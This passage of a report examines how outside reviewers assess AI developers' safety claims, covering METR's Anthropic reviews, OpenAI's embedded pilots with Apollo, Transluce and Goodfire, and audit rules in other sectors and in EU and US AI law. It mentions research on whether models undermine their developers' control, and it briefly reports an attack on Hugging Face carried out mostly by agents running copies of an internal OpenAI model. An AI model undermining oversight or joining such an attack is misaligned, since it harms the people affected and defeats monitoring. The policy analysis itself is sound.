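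Anthropic could also have blocked the review altogether. A right of veto weakens favourable reviews as evidence even if the company never uses it, because the public can't tell whether unfavourable ones were blocked. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, six of them favourable, and the company blocks three of the other four. The public then sees six favourable reviews out of seven. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not block them.

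In May 2026 METR published a harsher review of a section in another Anthropic report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic again cited a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

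A headline such as "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be accurate for this review but would leave out METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Allowing publication does count in Anthropic's favour.

### How much assurance does a review give?

A company can say that outsiders have reviewed its evidence whether they spent an afternoon with a summary or a year with the raw records. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues (January 2026), proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish between such reviews. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

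METR's reviews of Anthropic seem to belong near the bottom of this scale. They lasted from a few weeks to about two months and depended heavily on Anthropic's own answers. METR looked for inconsistencies, but it had few ways to detect a careful lie. To detect one, an auditor would need records that the company could not change without being noticed, such as logs whose digests an outside witness holds.

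Reviews also differ in purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as evaluations that either confirm a developer's safety claims or add evidence to them. In a confirmatory review, the reviewer checks whether the developer's evidence supports its claim. This is efficient because the developer has already done most of the work, but the reviewer may never look at a danger the developer didn't mention. METR partly avoided this problem in its Opus 4.6 review by proposing a condition that Anthropic had left out. It wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion depended on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards.

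### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, after details of the attack on Hugging Face emerged, Anthropic pledged to bring in outside evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the four outside pilot assessments that followed in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the pilots also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

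Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of each group's pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes more of Apollo's terms, along with OpenAI's descriptions of all four pilots.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
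| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, after any redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model at different stages, its transcripts and monitoring records, all from that run | Findings, after any redactions |
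| Transluce | How good and how complete OpenAI's alignment tests are | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | A report on released models only, after any redactions |
| Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models | Training runs, to find faults and improve alignment | Models' internals, through Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

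METR's pilot covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

In October METR published a proposal for assessing models that companies have not released. According to Mother Jones, METR wanted outsiders to have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR had in mind a broad survey of how a company's models misbehave rather than a study of one training run. According to thezvi, METR also asked to analyse internal incidents.

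METR may learn a lot about the one run, but it cannot see whether the same faults arise in other runs. A reviewer would face the same limit if the shuttle company shared every recording from one week of trials and none from the other weeks. Apollo's pilot partly fills this gap because it also covers models in use inside OpenAI. But thezvi points out that none of the four pilots will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

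### Who pays, and who chooses the staff?

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing, devices and a place to work. METR also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access to models and free use of them.

Refusing payment removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the reviewers still depend on the company for access. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, though the details are not final. If its first report is harsh, OpenAI can offer less access. Companies pay their financial auditors, but a company that is legally required to have audits cannot stop them after a bad one.

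Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is less clear. Thezvi thinks its role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is true, it is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But a group whose main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve a model is not well placed to judge whether the result is safe.

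OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Its protocols also cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts. CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take secrets to their rivals, and someone who has spent six weeks with an unreleased model would know things a competitor wants.

Mother Jones objects that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much. OpenAI could, in principle, use its approval of staff to keep out a researcher for being too critical. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. That is better than no appeal, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

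### Who may talk to whom?

OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if any other OpenAI employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help reviewers find their blind spots. She also objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

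The restriction matters most for problems that nobody wrote down. An employee who has noticed a flaw in the monitoring system may not want to describe it to an outsider if the company has to know about the conversation. Recent firings may add to that reluctance. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders.

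All three criticised the November terms. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak knew better than most what outside investigators need, though people a company has just dismissed may have a grievance against it. Transluce, which has no such grievance, says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

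OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for assessments of this kind and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Apollo can publish what an employee says in an approved conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from a report that presents one person's misunderstanding as fact, but it also lets the company keep an accurate but undocumented statement out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions.

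### Who controls the report?

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on several grounds, but has agreed not to withhold information or redact Apollo's reports merely because the information might look bad. Only OpenAI knows what it has withheld and why, so Apollo will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept the agreement.

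Both groups can describe the limits they worked under. Transluce plans to publish what access it asked for, which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee. These terms are better than those of the summer's monitoring exercise, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions.

The restriction on Transluce's subject matter may have the largest effect. Its staff will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish any results about such models. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of such a model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and badly on internal ones, the public would read only about the good results on released models.

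On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quoted Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The article may be describing the terms announced in November rather than a later change. Under those terms, Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess.

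## What do the rules of different sectors let a reviewer see?

Apollo can see what OpenAI agreed to show it. In older industries, laws and standards settle many of the terms of a review before it starts: who the reviewer is, who appoints and pays them, which evidence they may demand, whether they may run their own tests, and what the public can read afterwards.

### Rail: an assessor the company hires

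Under EU law, a railway company planning a change that is significant for safety, such as a new signalling system, needs an independent body to assess how it has managed the risks. Britain kept much the same rule after leaving the EU. The company usually appoints and pays the assessor, who must be accredited or officially recognised. The company can reject any of the assessor's conclusions, but must justify doing so in writing.

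The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) describes the work of an independent safety assessor (ISA) in any industry. For the shuttle, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The assessor learns how the shuttle works, where it will run and what harm it could do, and brings in specialists where their own knowledge is thin.
2. The assessor decides how rigorous to be, based on the worst harm the shuttle could cause and how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors. The company's own risk estimate can't settle this, because an error in the safety case may be the reason the risk looks small.
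3. The assessor writes a plan that sets out which parts of the argument to check, how deeply, by what methods and when, and which documents the company has to supply.
4. The assessor checks the argument and evidence, and then the company's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. If some evidence is unexpectedly weak, the assessor revises the plan and looks harder at the rest.
5. The assessor reports the conclusions, with reasons and evidence for them. The company may comment on a draft but may not veto it or require changes.

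Experience can count for or against a company in the second step. A company new to driverless vehicles may make mistakes through unfamiliarity, and one that has built many may have become complacent.

The guidance gives examples of less and more rigorous checks:

| Evidence | Less rigorous | More rigorous |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Check that they are credible | Structured reading by several reviewers |
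| Calculations | Check that the result is plausible | Repeat them, try a different method, and vary the assumptions |
| Tests | Check that the results are plausible | Assess the tests' relevance, coverage, method, conduct and results |
| List of hazards | Informal assessment | Structured check for missing or wrong entries |

The rigorous check of a calculation includes recomputing it and repeating it independently, but the rigorous check of a test is only an inspection. An assessor who did only what the table lists would therefore not run any tests, such as driving the shuttle at a dummy. The assessor can plan to do more, but the guidance creates no legal right to evidence, so access depends on the contract and any applicable law.

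### Civil aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has much stronger powers. A manufacturer seeking approval for an aircraft must allow any inspection and any flight or ground test the FAA needs to determine whether the aircraft complies with the rules. In practice, the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf but are paid by the manufacturer.

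Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated it was too high.

During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about this, but key FAA certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, had found in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. The information was spread over so many documents that it was difficult to assess. Even with access to all of them, a reviewer would still have had to combine the information.

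Boeing had used a simulator to study how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure, which set off several other cockpit alerts at the same time. Rerunning Boeing's test would have repeated this omission, but the FAA had the power to design a different test.

A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Pilots were usually assumed to respond in about four seconds. According to the committee, Boeing did not share this result with the FAA, and employees acting for the FAA failed in several cases to pass on important information.

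A law passed in December 2020 strengthened manufacturers' duty to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The public normally sees little certification evidence, and most of these details came out only because of the crashes.

### Nuclear power: a regulator that companies cannot choose

In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the safety cases of nuclear sites. Operators pay for its work but can't choose a different regulator. ONR can demand documents, inspect sites and commission its own analyses. It samples each safety case, concentrating on what matters most for safety.

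In its published principles, ONR expects a safety case to be "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete" for its purpose. For software that protects a reactor, it asks for both evidence that the developers worked to a high standard and a separate examination of the finished software by people independent of them. That examination would still be useful if the developers' records were misleading.

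In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected to the design of a new reactor, the EPR. The system that ran the plant in normal use had too many connections to the one that protected it when something went wrong, so both might fail together. The shuttle's two braking channels had the same kind of problem because they shared a power supply. The British design later gained a backup system that doesn't use computers.

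The regulators raised the objection before anyone had started building an EPR in Britain, when the design was still relatively easy to change. For new reactor designs, the public can read ONR's assessments and the developer's safety case with the sensitive parts removed.

### Driverless vehicles: approval depends on the country

Under UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, the maker of an autonomous vehicle writes a safety case and has it independently assessed. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The national regulator can demand records, test vehicles and order recalls, but it doesn't approve a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale.

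The EU requires approval before a vehicle goes on the market. A national authority, or a technical service working for it, examines the manufacturer's safety documents, audits how the company manages safety and tests the vehicle. The manufacturer pays for this and can choose which country's authority to apply to. Britain passed its own approval law in 2024 and plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

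Trials come under different rules. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021) advises the people who review safety cases for trials at British test sites, but adds no legal requirements. It recommends less scrutiny for a trial on a closed track with a safety driver than for one on a public road with only a remote operator. If the shuttle company moved from the first kind of trial to the second, the reviewer should ask for more evidence about the driving system, because nobody in the vehicle could take over.

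### Medical devices: inspections with a warning

In the EU, the maker of a medical device above the lowest risk classes generally has to get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products. The maker chooses and pays the notified body. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices itself and charges a fee set under federal law.

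The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times over about a decade and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the company's business records or the implants. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test medical devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply, and such evidence was hard to get without those checks. Current EU law requires notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years, and to test samples or check how they were made during the audit.

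The FDA publishes a summary of the safety and effectiveness data for each high-risk device it approves. EU law requires a public summary for implants and other devices in the highest risk class. Readers can inspect the reasoning in these summaries but usually can't recompute the results, because the summaries leave out individual patients' records.

### High-risk AI in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed evidence requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The provider must write technical documentation before selling such a system, covering the design, the data and the testing, including test logs and signed and dated test reports. The system must also automatically record events while it runs.

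The provider has to keep the documentation for ten years. It has to keep the automatic logs for only six months, unless another law says otherwise. A reviewer who arrives after a year may therefore find a signed test report but no record of how the system behaved in use.

National authorities can demand the documentation, the logs, and the data used to train and test the system. They can also get the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have not been enough. For most high-risk uses, though, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outsider has to check the system before it goes on sale. A notified body must assess some biometric systems, and it must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. The public can see an entry in a database, but the entry doesn't include the test reports.

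These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the act, which include recruitment and credit, and 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

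Machinery is now handled separately, and the European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules. Road vehicles, trains and aircraft were already handled in a similar way, so a reviewer of the shuttle would mostly rely on vehicle law.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2026. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an online connection or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

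On paper, the Commission's powers go well beyond what METR had at Anthropic or OpenAI, because the developer can't decline the review or choose the reviewer. But an outside research group can use these powers only if the Commission appoints it. The public gets a summary of the content used to train the model, but has no general right to read the Commission's evaluation.

### Illinois: an audit every year

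The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its strictest rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Among the states with such laws, which include California and New York, only Illinois requires this, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

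The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't specify whether "materials" includes the model, so an auditor who wants to run tests may have to negotiate for access.

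The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. The law sets the topics that the framework must address but lets the developer set the limits on risk, so a developer could pass the audit by setting weak limits and following them.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material itself. Readers of the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring got no such description.

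The state also gets the redacted copy. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The state might therefore struggle to find out if the developer removed too much.

The law also says developers may not prevent safety staff from reporting serious dangers or violations to the state, or punish them for doing so. But this protection doesn't cover reports to outside auditors, so an auditor may have the same trouble learning about undocumented problems as Apollo's staff had at OpenAI.

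The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the audit rule applies. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that most of the law takes effect in January 2027, a year before the audit rule does, which leaves time to train auditors.

### California and New York

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires AI developers to have an audit. SB 813 gives the state until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which developers may hire at market rates (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law gives these organisations no right to see evidence, and the annual reports they must send the state cover their methods and funding, not their findings about particular models. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls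 the framework voluntary.

A developer might still want an audit as protection in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

California's AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors can't audit their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the company being audited in the previous 12 months. They also can't negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not.

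AB 1405 requires auditors to state in their reports any important gaps in their evidence or access. A reader could then learn whether the auditor saw 80 transcripts or 1,300. However, the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* relies on developers' own reports. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also say how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any.

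Under New York's RAISE Act, a new state office will receive summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. The act's reporting rules don't give the office a right to see transcripts or test models. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the office can make further rules and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

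### The rules side by side

| Rules | Reviewer | Who appoints and pays | Evidence the reviewer may demand | Own tests? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, EU and Britain | Accredited or recognised assessor | Usually the company | Records of how the company managed the risks | Depends on the contract | Usually little |
| Aviation, US | FAA, partly through the manufacturer's employees | Government funds the FAA; the manufacturer pays its employees | Whatever the FAA needs to judge compliance | Yes | Little, except after accidents |
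| Nuclear, UK | ONR | Set by law; operators pay | Safety case and site records | Yes, or ONR commissions them | Assessments; edited safety cases for new designs |
| Driverless vehicles, EU | National authority or its technical service | Manufacturer chooses the authority and pays | Safety documents and management records | Yes | Little of the safety case |
| Medical devices, EU | Notified body | Manufacturer | Technical documentation and samples | Yes | Summaries for the highest-risk devices |
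| Medical devices, US | FDA | Set by law; manufacturer pays a fee | Trial results and manufacturing records | Usually asks the manufacturer for more tests | Summaries for approved high-risk devices |
| High-risk AI, EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 | National authority; notified body for some biometric systems | Governments fund authorities; provider pays the notified body | Documentation, logs and data; source code if necessary | Yes | Database entry |
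| General-purpose AI, EU, since August 2026 | European Commission or its experts | The Commission | Documents, model access and source code | Yes | Summary of training content |
| Illinois, from January 2028 | Private auditor | Developer | "Materials reasonably necessary" | Not stated | Summary and redacted report |
| California, from 2028 and 2029 | Designated or registered auditor | Developer, if it wants an audit | No right stated | No right stated | Information about auditors, not their findings |
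| New York, from January 2027 | State office | Set by law; developers share the cost | Summaries and incident reports | No right stated | Framework and risk summaries |

### Do stronger rights find more faults?

Companies that want to sell a drug in the US have to tell the FDA about their trials, whether or not they publish them. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in journals. The FDA judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive. Journals had published only 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. A reviewer limited to the journals would have missed most of the unfavourable results, which the FDA could see because it had a right to the full set of trials. The study doesn't show whether the FDA made better decisions as a result.

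An experiment has also tested whether it matters who appoints and pays the reviewer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year trial, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected a group of factories to have auditors assigned to them and paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than auditors chosen by factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited also cut their pollution.

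The researchers changed how auditors were appointed, paid and checked all at once, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much simpler than judging a safety case. Still, the result is a reason to worry about the Illinois audits, in which the developer chooses and pays the auditor and nobody has to repeat the auditor's work.

The evidence from AI is weaker. Investigators at OpenAI corrected their account after they got more transcripts, and METR's questions led Anthropic to discover a problem in its own training. Both cases suggest that access helps, but nobody repeated either review with less access to see what it would have missed.

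Counting the faults found in each sector wouldn't settle the matter either, because a low count may mean weak reviewers or safe products. Reviewers with broad access can also miss a danger, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX despite having the right to run almost any test. A fair comparison would give groups of reviewers different levels of access to the same system, preferably one with known faults planted in it, and count how many each group found.
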